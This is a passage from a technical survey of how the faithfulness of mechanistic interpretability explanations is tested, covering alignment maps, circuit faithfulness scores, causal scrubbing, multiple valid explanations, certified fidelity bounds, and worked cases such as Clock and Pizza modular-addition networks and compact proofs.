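The combination h₁ + 2h₂ − h₃ equals (a + b) + 2c − (a − b), which is 2(b + c). Rotating the space of the three units can therefore make one axis measure b + c. For the base 1, 2, 3 the combination is 10, and for the source 4, 5, 7 it is 24. Moving the base along this axis until the combination reaches 24 changes the units from 3, 3 and −1 to 5⅓, 7⅔ and −3⅓. The output is then 5⅓ + 7⅔ = 13, as the b + c account requires. The same rotation works for every base and source, so the account's score rises from 10% to 100%.

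The rotation succeeds only because of h₃, which the network doesn't use. Removing h₃ wouldn't change the network's output for any input, and the a + b account would still pass. But the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) would then produce identical hidden units, although b + c is 5 for the first and 4 for the second, so no map could recover b + c from those units. The b + c account passed because the rotation connected information that the network ignores to units that control its output.

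*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can happen in language models. It begins with a thought experiment in which a language model gains a unit that records whether the subject of a sentence is male or female. The unit connects to nothing, so the model behaves as before. A map can still combine this unit with the direction that makes the next verb singular or plural. Interventions using that map will then make it look as if the model chooses "is" after "the man" and "are" after "the woman", which no competent model does.

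They call such a combination a parasite feature. It needs one direction that separates the inputs into two groups and another that steers the output. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that if the groups are far enough apart compared with the spread within each, some reversible linear map makes the false account pass. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

Their experiments used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. In a Pythia model with a billion parameters, these maps made the subject's gender appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. In Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, they tested the more plausible account that the model adds two-digit numbers by carrying a 1 when the last digits add up to 10 or more. For example, 27 + 64 involves a carry and 18 + 11 does not. Replacing the model's carry value for the first sum with its "no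 carry" value from the second should therefore change its answer from 91 to 81.

Rotations could not make the account fit, but the slightly more flexible maps could. Sutter, Yao and colleagues then removed the two directions the best map had used. The model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, and removing random pairs of directions left it at about 99.1%. So the model hardly needed these directions to add. This is strong evidence but not proof because, as they point out, models can compensate for missing parts. Llama may still carry the 1 elsewhere, in a form the maps missed.

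Another check is to compare the direction that separates the inputs with the direction that steers the output. The two were at right angles for both parasite features, but they could line up for a genuine feature, subject-verb number agreement.

### Testing the map on new inputs

A map that only stores answers should fail on new inputs. Sutter, Minder and colleagues confirmed this for the sentences about giving. The non-linear map's accuracy was low when the people in the test sentences had different names from those in the training sentences. They describe the map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting, which is learning particular examples instead of a general rule.

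Generalisation is central to Geiger, Harding and Icard's reply. They compare the theorem with arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who held that on a loose enough definition, almost any physical system runs almost any program. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm for which an alignment map exists, since the map lets someone control the network's output in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every such algorithm is a good explanation, because people usually want to know what a network will do in situations they haven't tested, or after more training.

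Suppose a child can tell whether two pairs of faces show the same relation, and a psychologist explains that the child checks whether the faces in each pair are the same, then compares the results. If the explanation is right, the child should also succeed with arrows, provided they can tell "up" from "down". Geiger, Harding and Icard cite evidence that accounts of language models can support similar predictions. Researchers who had used linear maps to find the causal variables for a task could better predict how a model would handle variants of it, such as a change of currency in a task that asked whether a price lay between two numbers.

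The test is useful, but its strength depends on how different the new inputs are. In most of the experiments by Sutter, Minder and colleagues, including those on random networks, the maps also worked on examples outside the training set, as long as these were of the same kind. The rotation that makes the b+c account fit works for all numbers, not just digits, so no choice of inputs would make it fail.

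### Counting the map as part of the explanation

A third reply is to count the alignment map towards the length of the explanation, as with the adapters in a self-contained package. The b+c account fits into one line, but the map from the proof must specify an output between 0 and 27 for each of 999,000 combinations, which takes about 4.8 million bits as a plain list. A short program could generate the list, but it would have to calculate a + (b + c) each time. The supposed explanation would then contain the addition twice, once in the account and once in the map, making it clear that the map was computing the sum itself.

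Sutter, Minder and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much added complexity in the map a given gain in accuracy justifies. Researchers had the same difficulty with probes, small models that learn to read a variable from a network's activations. A powerful probe may learn to compute the variable on its own, so its success doesn't show that the network has learned to compute it. Researchers proposed measuring how well a probe could memorise arbitrary labels and choosing the probe with the shortest total description, but they reached no consensus.

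Counting bits would not expose the misleading rotation either, since three small numbers (1, 2 and −1) are enough to describe its axis. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) suggests further safeguards, such as keeping the groups of variables separate and intervening on several variables at once. It presents these as ways to reduce the problem, not eliminate it.

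The weights of the adding network show that the unit h₁ adds a and b, the output adds c, and no unit computes b + c. A researcher who finds a promising alignment in a larger network can look for the same kind of evidence by tracing which earlier units produce the variable and which later units use it. This takes more work than calculating an accuracy score, but it tests whether the network performs the steps in the account.

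## How approximate faithfulness is measured

Researchers who study large networks usually report a score, such as 86%, instead of requiring an exact match, and they treat a high score as evidence that an explanation is roughly right. This drops premise 2, that a faithful explanation must reproduce everything, so the four-premise argument no longer applies directly. But a comprehensible explanation with a high score answers the argument only if the score measures how faithful the explanation is.

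### What a score of 86% means

Suppose a language model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The model gives every possible next word a number called a logit, and words with higher logits are more probable. The logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" therefore measures how strongly the model prefers the right name. Researchers average this difference over many sentences for the full model, for the circuit with everything else ablated, and for a baseline with the circuit ablated too. The circuit's score is

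faithfulness = (circuit − baseline) / (full model − baseline).

If the full model averages 4.0, the baseline 0.5 and the circuit 3.5, the score is (3.5 − 0.5)/(4.0 − 0.5), or about 86%. Some researchers leave out the baseline, which would make the score 3.5/4.0, or 87.5%.

The 86% figure compares averages, so it is not the share of sentences the circuit gets right or the share of the mechanism it contains. The circuit might average 3.5 by giving 3.5 for every sentence, or by giving 4.0 for seven sentences out of eight and 0 for the eighth. It could even score 100% or more by giving 8 for half the sentences and 0 for the rest.

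A circuit can also score higher on a task than the model it came from. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied sentences like the one about Mary and found that some attention heads, which move information between words, lower the logit of the right name. Leaving these heads out makes the circuit better at the task but less like the model.

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of finding circuits, therefore measures both the average score across circuits of many sizes and the average distance of those scores from 100%. Suppose a method's circuits score 80%, 120%, 110% and 100% as they grow to include the whole model. The average score is 102.5%, which looks almost perfect, but the average distance is 12.5 points. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommends the distance for anyone who wants to explain the model's full algorithm,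 including its undesirable parts. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that the distance penalises methods for correctly identifying components that work against the right answer, because adding these to a small circuit lowers its score. This is a fair objection to using the distance to rank methods, and it also means that a small circuit can score badly even if all its components are important.

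*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) points out that a score also needs a point of comparison. A score of 86% is impressive if random circuits of the same size score 5%, but not if they score 80%. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), a circuit of 79 heads kept about 60% of the model's preference for the right answer, while a random set of about the same size did roughly as badly as no heads.

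### One exception behind a 95% score

Suppose a bank's network refuses applicants whose debt payments exceed 40% of their income, and also refuses everyone over 70. An analyst compares the 40% rule alone with the network's decisions on 10,000 applicants. The rule matches 95% of the decisions, but it is wrong about all 500 applicants over 70 whose payments are 40% of their income or less.

A second network applies the 40% rule with 500 exceptions scattered at random, and the rule scores 95% on this network too. The score is the same whether the exceptions follow a short rule that the analyst missed or have no short description. A score below 100% is therefore not evidence for premise 4, and an explanation that scores close to 100% may still omit an important reason.

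In real circuits, an average score can hide large differences between individual sentences. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, calculated the score of Wang and colleagues' circuit separately for each sentence. The circuit matched the model well on average but not on many individual sentences, and a few scores reached tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst cases along with the average.

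### Completeness and minimality

Suppose two units, A and B, can each produce a network's right answer, but B outputs zero whenever A is active. A circuit that contains only A scores 100%. If a researcher then removes A from both the circuit and the full network, the network still produces the right answer through B, but the circuit can't. Wang and colleagues found attention heads like B, which copy the right name into the output only when the usual heads are missing.

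They therefore proposed two further criteria. A circuit C is complete if it contains every component that the model M uses for the task. To test this, researchers remove the same components K from both and check that

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

is small for every subset K of the circuit, where F is the average logit difference. Their own circuit has 26 heads, and so about 67 million subsets, which means that researchers can try only some of them. It did better than a simpler circuit but failed the hardest tests. *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024) uses a different check, which is to remove the whole circuit and see whether the rest of the model can still do the task. That would reveal B at once.

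A circuit is minimal if it contains no irrelevant components. A component is relevant if removing it changes the circuit's performance, at least after some set of other components has been removed. For example, if removing component A alone changes nothing, but removing it after component B makes the circuit fail, then A belongs in the circuit. Without this criterion, the entire model would always be the best circuit, because it is perfectly faithful and complete.

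Completeness can require more than a true account of the model's reasons. On ordinary inputs, B doesn't affect the answer, and "A supplies the answer" correctly describes the mechanism. A reader needs to know about B only to understand what would happen if A failed.

### Causal scrubbing

Circuit scores test which components matter but not what they do. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* tests both by replacing activations in every way that, according to the explanation, should not hurt the network's performance.

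In Redwood Research's example, a network receives three numbers and should answer "true" if the first or the second is above 3. According to the explanation, unit A checks the first number, unit B checks the second, and unit D combines the results. Unit C and the third number don't matter. One round of the test might go as follows:

1. Choose a reference input at random, such as 5, 6, 7. The right answer is "true".
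2. Choose another input for which D should have the same value, such as 8, 0, 4.
3. For this input, A should register only that 8 is above 3. Replace it with another input whose first number is above 3, such as 4, 9, 1. Compute A from the 4, taking the second and third numbers from a random input.
4. Similarly, B should register only that 0 is not above 3. Compute B from another second number that is not above 3, such as 1, and take the other two numbers from a random input.
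5. Compute C from a random input.
6. Feed these values of A, B and C into D, and compare the network's output with the right answer for the reference input.

If the explanation is right, the network still answers "true", even though its activations come from unrelated inputs. If A also responds to the third number, the network will answer incorrectly in some rounds. After many rounds, the researcher compares the average error with that of the original network.

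Redwood Research takes the replacement values from other inputs because it is testing whether a component carries relevant information, not whether the network could work without it. Setting the component to zero or to its average instead can put the network into a state that never normally occurs.

Redwood Research acknowledges that the test can't eliminate every wrong explanation. The test checks only whether inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent are interchangeable. A vague explanation treats few inputs as equivalent, so it permits few replacements and passes easily. For example, "the network computes its answer from the whole input" permits no replacements, so it always passes.

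### How scores depend on the method of ablation

Miller and colleagues list six choices that researchers make when they test a circuit. Researchers decide how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate components or the connections between them, what values to substitute, and at which words in the sentence to substitute them. They also decide whether to remove information from a normal run or restore it to a corrupted one, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies, and each used a different combination.

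These choices can change how faithful a circuit appears. Wang and colleagues' circuit scored 87% by their own method, but above 100% or below 0% by other reasonable methods. Ablating connections at specific words, the method that best fits their claims about the circuit, gave a median score well above 100%.

A circuit's faithfulness score even depends on whether we average across sentences before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit differences for two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. Averaging first gives 2.25/2.5, or 90%. Dividing first gives 75% and 150%, which average 112.5%.

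Some of the variation arises because ablation methods differ in what information they remove. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer that a program had compiled from written instructions, so they knew its algorithm. One connection carried only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Replacing its value with one from another input therefore changes nothing, while setting it to zero destroys the information, so the connection counts as part of the circuit only when ablation means setting values to zero. Three automated methods for finding circuits had seemed to make mistakes on this network and a similar one, but all three recovered the correct circuits perfectly once those circuits were defined using the same kind of ablation as the methods used.

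In the sentence about Mary, setting components to zero tests the whole process, including the decision to produce a name. Substituting averages tests only how the model chooses between the names. Both are legitimate things to test, and a score is informative if the researcher says which one it measures. The choice of averaging order can't be justified in the same way.

Recent results show the same sensitivity. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, a larger circuit of 189 heads outperformed the full model, and on one kind of task it scored 1.26 with values from other inputs and 1.62 with averages. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) changed the sentences instead. One circuit with 5% of GPT-2's connections scored 7% on the two-person sentences used to find it, −41% when the sentences included filler, and −62% when they mentioned three people.

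### Many explanations that fit one network

More than one explanation may get a perfect score. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three units each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They looked for explanations in two ways.

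In the first, they ran every possible circuit as a separate network and kept those that always gave the right answer. They then tried to interpret each unit in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that matched the unit's activations. In the second, they started with two algorithms for XOR and searched the network for units that could stand for each step, requiring an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%.

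| Search | What passed perfectly |
|---|---|
| Circuits first | 85 circuits, with an average of about 536 interpretations each, or 45,543 in all |
| Algorithms first | Both algorithms, in a total of 159 different places |

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

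Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

These results show that the tests are too easy, as does Sutter and colleagues' theorem about unrestricted alignment maps. The results don't support the claim that no explanation is both faithful and comprehensible, because that would require every comprehensible explanation to fail, and thousands passed.

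Some of the explanations may also be compatible. A network may compute its answer in two places at once, so two circuits can both be real but incomplete. The list of permitted gates can also create false choices. Suppose a unit adds the two inputs, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. It looks like an OR gate if the cut-off is between 0 and 1, and an AND gate if it is between 1 and 2. Both interpretations can pass if other units supply what each leaves out. But it is better to describe the unit as counting how many inputs are 1, which is just as easy to understand.

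Méloux and colleagues suggest that multiple explanations may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a network. They matter more to someone who wants to know why it actually behaves as it does. A comprehensible explanation with a perfect score could still be the wrong one, so a score alone can't refute premise 4 for a particular network. Ruling out the alternatives requires evidence from the weights or from interventions on the parts that the explanation omits.

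### When two interpretations are equivalent

To count explanations, we need a way to tell whether two of them are really different. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) defines two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Two interpretations implemented by the same network may therefore still differ, because another network could implement only one of them.

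Their definition also allows for degrees of equivalence. The distance between two interpretations is the largest distance from any implementation of either one to the nearest implementation of the other. The interpretations are approximately equivalent if this distance is below some limit ε.

Nobody can list every implementation, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence from samples. They change parts of a network outside its circuit, which produces a variant that works in the same way. They then check whether the variant's activations are closer to the original's than to a second network's. If the original and the second network use the same method, the variant should be closer to the original about half the time. The resulting score, called congruity, is near 1 in that case and 0 when the variant is always closer to the original. For example, if the variant is closer to the original in 110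 of 200 comparisons, congruity is 0.9.

To test the measure, they wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two look for duplicates by counting. They turned each program into 100 different transformers. Congruity was high between transformers built from the same program. It averaged 0.43 between transformers that used different sorting methods, and was only 0.01 between those that sorted and those that counted. All the transformers did the task almost perfectly, so comparing their outputs could hardly have revealed these differences.

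Sun and Toneva also prove that similar activations imply similar interpretations, but only within limits:

distance between interpretations ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + distance between activations + error terms

Here κ measures how much the implementations of one interpretation can differ. The implementations of a vague interpretation vary widely, so κ is large and the bound is weak. A companion theorem gives a lower bound, so very different activations imply different interpretations.

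The method can show that two networks work alike without showing how either works. That could still make large models easier to explain, because researchers could study a small model and apply what they learn to a large one. On sentences like the one about Mary, congruity averaged 0.73 within one family of language models, 0.92 within another, and 0.13 between the two. But researchers must know which components lie outside the circuit to use the method, so any mistakes in finding the circuit carry over to the comparison.

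### Trading coverage for faithfulness

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) come closest to measuring the dilemma directly in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*. They ask whether an account that passes 70% of interchange interventions is mostly right or completely misleading, and they address the question by letting different accounts apply to different inputs.

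Researchers trained GPT-2 to add three numbers from 1 to 10. Up to the fourth layer, the model kept the numbers separate, and by the eleventh it had computed the total. In between, no single account of what it had added so far was fully accurate. The most accurate was that it had added the first two numbers, perhaps because the model processes text from left to right, so the third number can't affect how it processes the second.

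A combined model assigns each input to one of several simple accounts, or to a trivial account that says only that the network produces the right answer. The trivial account is always faithful but explains nothing. Pîslar and colleagues define the strength of a combined model as

strength = 1 − (inputs assigned to the trivial account / all inputs).

For each simple account, the method first tests swaps between every pair of inputs. It then adds inputs to the account's group, starting with those that pass most often, as long as the group's interchange intervention accuracy stays above a chosen threshold.

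The paper's clearest figures come from a second task, in which GPT-2 evaluated logical expressions such as "not (A and not B)". The task had 64 possible inputs.

| Accounts of the tenth layer | Required faithfulness | Share of inputs explained |
|---|---|---|
| Single accounts | 100% | 50% or less |
| One combination | 100% | 75% |
| Another combination | 100% | 88% |
| Single or combined accounts | 80% | 100% |

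Demanding more faithfulness reduces the share of inputs that an account can explain. But combinations of accounts explain many more inputs than single accounts do, without any loss of faithfulness. So a different simple account can explain much of what a single account leaves out.

Combining accounts makes the explanation harder to follow, which strength doesn't measure. A reader has to know which account applies to each input, and the procedure lists the inputs for each account but gives no rule for assigning them. Such a list is manageable for 64 inputs but not for every possible prompt. If the groups followed a simple rule, such as "expressions that begin with 'not'", the combined model would be both more faithful and easy to follow. The scores also cover only swaps between inputs in the same group, so they don't test what happens when a value from one group enters a calculation in another.

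### Testing the measures themselves

One way to test a measure is to apply it to systems whose correct explanations are already known. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (July 2026) tests more than thirty measures on ten simulated systems, including a gas, a population of predators and prey, and the transistors of an old computer processor. The benchmark pairs each correct explanation with deliberately incorrect ones.

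Measures that looked only at outputs, or at what information the system contained, did not reliably distinguish faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. Measures based on interventions did better, but not all of them were good enough. In six cases designed to be difficult, interchange intervention accuracy detected only two of the wrong explanations, while a new measure, the causal abstraction error, detected all six. It averages the distance between what the explanation predicts after an intervention and what the system does. It also intervenes on the parts of the system that the explanation leaves out. For example, to test a claim that a network ignores overdrafts, it puts random values into the units that record them and checks whether the decision changes.

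This lets researchers test omission instead of assuming it. But random values may put a system into states it would never reach by itself, which was Redwood Research's objection to zeros and averages. In one of the six cases, these extra interventions also raised the error of the correct explanation, making it harder to distinguish from the wrong one.

The number of tests needed depends mainly on how rare the mistakes are, not on the size of the network. If an explanation is wrong on a fraction p of inputs, the number of random tests needed to find a mistake is proportional to 1/p. The bank's rule about people over 70 affects one applicant in 20, so 59 tests have a 95% chance of including at least one such applicant. For an exception that affects one applicant in 10,000, the same chance would take about 30,000 tests.

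Measured scores are also subject to chance. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats a score as an estimate of an average over a stated set of inputs and interventions, and calculates how far off it could be. If a researcher decides in advance to run n tests, each with a result between 0 and 1, the true average lies within

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the measured one with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 tests and 95% confidence, this is 4.3 percentage points, so a measured 86% means somewhere between about 82% and 90%.

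That guarantee fails if the researcher keeps checking the results and stops when they look good. A simple correction that allows for unlimited checking widens the margin to 9.5 points. Asiaee also uses a more efficient method, in which an imaginary gambler bets against each possible value of the true average. If the gambler's money grows twentyfold, the researcher can reject that value with 95% confidence. In one experiment, this method reduced the number of tests needed to certify a score of at least 90% from 1,219 to 93.

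The experiment compared a network that recognises handwritten digits with a simplified version that had half as many units in one layer. The two networks agreed 98.4% of the time when each remaining unit had a 10% chance of being part of a swap, but only 55.9% of the time when the chance was 50%. Both figures are correct, but they apply to interventions of different severity, so a certificate has to state how severe the interventions were.

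The method needs scores between 0 and 1, so Asiaee counts any circuit that outperforms the full model as matching it exactly. This hides the overshooting that Miller and colleagues found. Asiaee also stresses that certifying a score doesn't show that the explanation captures the network's causal structure. With enough tests, the method would certify all 159 perfect alignments that Méloux and colleagues found in their XOR network, including those that contradict one another.

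## Small networks whose computation has been worked out

Premise 4 is false as a general rule if people can understand even one true account of how a trained network works. High scores alone can't show that such an account exists, but some networks are small enough for researchers to check an account against the weights and against the output for every possible input.

### Adding on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113. It has one layer, with four attention heads, 512 hidden units and about 226,000 weights. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest, which suggests that it had memorised the answers. It got nearly all the other pairs right only after about 10,000 passes through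 the data. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

Nanda and colleagues looked for the mechanism behind this behaviour and found that the network arranges the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock face, and adds them by rotation. It works as follows:

1. The network converts each input a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle. Here w is 2πk/113, and the whole number k, called the frequency, determines how far apart neighbouring numbers are on the circle.
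2. The attention heads and hidden units combine the coordinates of a and b to get cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)). For example, cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. For every possible answer c, the output weights turn these into cos(w(a+b−c)). This equals 1 if c is the right answer and is smaller otherwise.
4. The network does this for several frequencies at once, adds up the results for each c, and chooses the c with the highest total.

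The same method is easy to check by hand modulo 7. The sum 3 + 6 is 9, which is 2 modulo 7. The table shows cos(2πk(3+6−c)/7) for each possible answer c at three frequencies k.

| Possible answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
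| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

One frequency is enough to give the right answer the highest score, but its neighbours score almost as high. With all three frequencies, the waves reinforce one another at 2 and largely cancel everywhere else.

Modulo 113 there are 56 frequencies, and the network relies on five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer gets a total of 5 and no other answer gets more than about 2.6. These totals depend only on a+b−c, so the method works for every pair of inputs.

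### Evidence from weights, activations and ablations

The weights show the five frequencies directly. As the input number goes from 0 to 112, the values the network assigns to it rise and fall in waves of only six frequencies, and the later parts of the network make significant use of five. The weights that turn hidden units into scores for the 113 answers are almost exactly a combination of ten waves, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The remainder is less than 0.55% of the size of the whole.

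The activations also fit the explanation. Nanda and colleagues compared the combinations of hidden activations used by the output weights with cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), and found that these formulas explained between 93% and 98% of the variation. Of the 512 hidden units, 433 closely followed a simple formula with a single frequency. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variation in the final scores.

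In the ablations, removing any of the five frequencies from the final scores made the network noticeably worse, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the five cut the loss by 70%. Replacing the activations of the 433 hidden units with values from the formulas raised the loss by only 3% and didn't change the accuracy. Blocking the ten directions from which the output weights take the cosines and sines raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that the network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

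The explanation leaves out about 5% of the variation in the scores, but the network can't be using this remainder to add, because it performs better without it. In this network, contrary to premise 4, shortening the description removed noise and kept the reasoning. The explanation is only approximate about the internal steps, but it is exact about which answer the network chooses, since the average loss on new pairs was about 0.00000024, too low for even one of them to be wrong.

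The explanation also helped to show what had happened during grokking. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, the network's results on both old and new pairs hardly changed, but removing the five frequencies harmed its performance on the old pairs more and more. The network was therefore building the circular method long before this showed in its behaviour. Its accuracy on new pairs jumped only later, as training removed what it had memorised. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describes grokking as the setting where researchers have demonstrated this kind of measurement most completely. According to the survey, the idea that memorisation and the general method compete during training also led to correct predictions of new effects, such as networks losing the general method after learning it.

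This case refutes Yampolskiy's general statement that a non-trivial explanation can't be both accurate and understandable, unless "accurate" means reproducing every activation. It doesn't refute claims about capable models, because this network can only add.

### The clock and the pizza

Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had fully reverse-engineered the network's algorithm. But they had not shown how the hidden units multiply cosines, and a similar network may add numbers by a different method.

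In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared two transformers that added numbers modulo 59. The ordinary one used the method above, which they call the Clock. The Clock has to multiply values from the two inputs, and attention makes this easy. In the other transformer, they fixed the attention to give every input the same weight. Without adjustable attention, that network used a different method, which they call the Pizza.

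The Pizza also places the two numbers on a circle, but then finds the point halfway between them. Pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the line identifies the sum. These lines divide the circle into slices, which give the method its name. The method works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is near the centre, where all the lines meet.

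For 3 + 6 modulo 7, with k = 1, the midpoint is only 0.22 from the centre of a circle with radius 1. For 1 + 1, which has the same answer, the midpoint is on the circle itself. The Pizza multiplies each of the Clock's cosines by this distance, so it is less decisive about 3 + 6:

| Total over k = 1, 2 and 3 | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer to 1 + 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Right answer to 3 + 6 | 3 | 1.75 |
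| Best wrong answer to 3 + 6 | −0.5 | 0.22 |

Both methods give the right answer, but they produce different patterns in the scores. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle at a time in the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores and the Clock formula about 75%. With a single circle, the network got only 32.8% of the sums right, and it failed completely at certain distances between the two numbers. It needs several circles because two numbers that are opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another.

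Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, then explained what the hidden units do in Pizza networks. They found that the hidden layer estimates the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles, as students do in a first calculus course. Each hidden unit has its own angle φ and contributes one rectangle. If φ runs all the way around the circle, the exact area is

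∫ ReLU(cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)) × cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c)),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The right-hand side is the score the network needs, apart from the distance factor. The formula requires the angle in a unit's output weights to be twice the angle in its input weights, which was almost exactly true of the trained network. Its rectangles missed the true area by only 3% to 5%.

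They also corrected the Pizza account. The complete scores of a supposed Pizza network fitted the Clock formula better, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86, because most hidden units also carry a weaker wave at twice their main frequency. This wave helps the right answer most when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the main circle, where the Pizza method is weakest. Zhong and colleagues had noticed the extra circles but thought they hardly affected the final answers. The original account therefore left out a real part of the mechanism, but the missing part was easy to describe.

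Many networks fit neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained, and 6% to 12% of the deeper ones, arranged the numbers in sufficiently neat circles. Others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later study.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, propose a single account of Clocks, Pizzas and networks with up to four layers. Each hidden unit in the first layer responds when the answer belongs to a particular group of numbers, and the groups for different frequencies overlap so that the right answer stands out. They compare this to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by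 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. The account applies to more networks than the Clock or Pizza descriptions do because it specifies less about how each network works.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, test an explanation by using it to prove that a network's accuracy is at least a certain percentage. Running the network on every possible input proves its exact accuracy, but this takes a lot of calculation and requires no understanding of the network. A good explanation should allow a shorter proof. The length of the proof measures how much the explanation compresses the calculation, and the gap between the proved and the actual accuracy measures how faithful the explanation is.

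The proof assumes worst-case values for any part of the network that the explanation doesn't cover, so a false explanation can make the guarantee low but not false. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method partly because it rewards both accuracy and simplicity.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 one-layer transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. These networks attend more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. Given 12, 40, 41 and 7, a typical network would give 41 about 77% of its attention and 40 nearly all the rest, so 41 would get the highest score.

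They wrote 102 proof strategies, which use this explanation to different degrees. Three of them show the trade-off:

| Proof strategy | Approximate number of calculations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million sequences | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat all numbers well below the largest as interchangeable | 2 million | 70.2% |

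The second strategy needs about four million times less calculation than the first and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. It works because, mathematically, a transformer of this kind that gets certain simple sequences right must also get the more varied ones right. The third strategy lowers the guarantee much more. It also depends on knowing that some quantities inside the network barely vary, and without a trick that uses this, the guarantee drops from 70.2% to 34.9%. Among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks that matched the explanation more closely.

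### Rival accounts of networks that combine permutations

Compact proofs also helped clarify a disagreement about networks that learn groups. A group is a collection of operations in which doing one and then another always has the same effect as a single operation in the collection, and every operation can be undone. Rotations of a clock hand form a group, and so do the 120 ways to reorder five cards. Researchers train a network to take two reorderings and output the single reordering that has the same effect as doing one and then the other.

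*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the circular method to such networks. It argued that the network represents each reordering as a matrix, or grid of numbers, and multiplies the matrices. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) examined the same kind of network but argued instead that hidden units distinguish between sets of reorderings called cosets, such as all those that move the first card to third place.

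Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained 100 networks on reorderings of five objects and tried to turn the coset and matrix accounts into proofs of the networks' accuracy. With the coset account, they could prove only a lower bound of 0% for every network. The matrix account didn't give a useful bound either, because it doesn't explain how the hidden units multiply.

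Their own account combines the two. The network represents each reordering by how it rearranges a small set of arrows, for instance five evenly spaced arrows in four-dimensional space, and it has at least one hidden unit for every pair of arrows. If all the pairs are present and have the right weights, the score of a possible answer depends only on how that answer differs from the right one, just as scores in modular addition depend only on a+b−c. An idealised version of the network therefore needs to be checked on only one of the 14,400 possible inputs.

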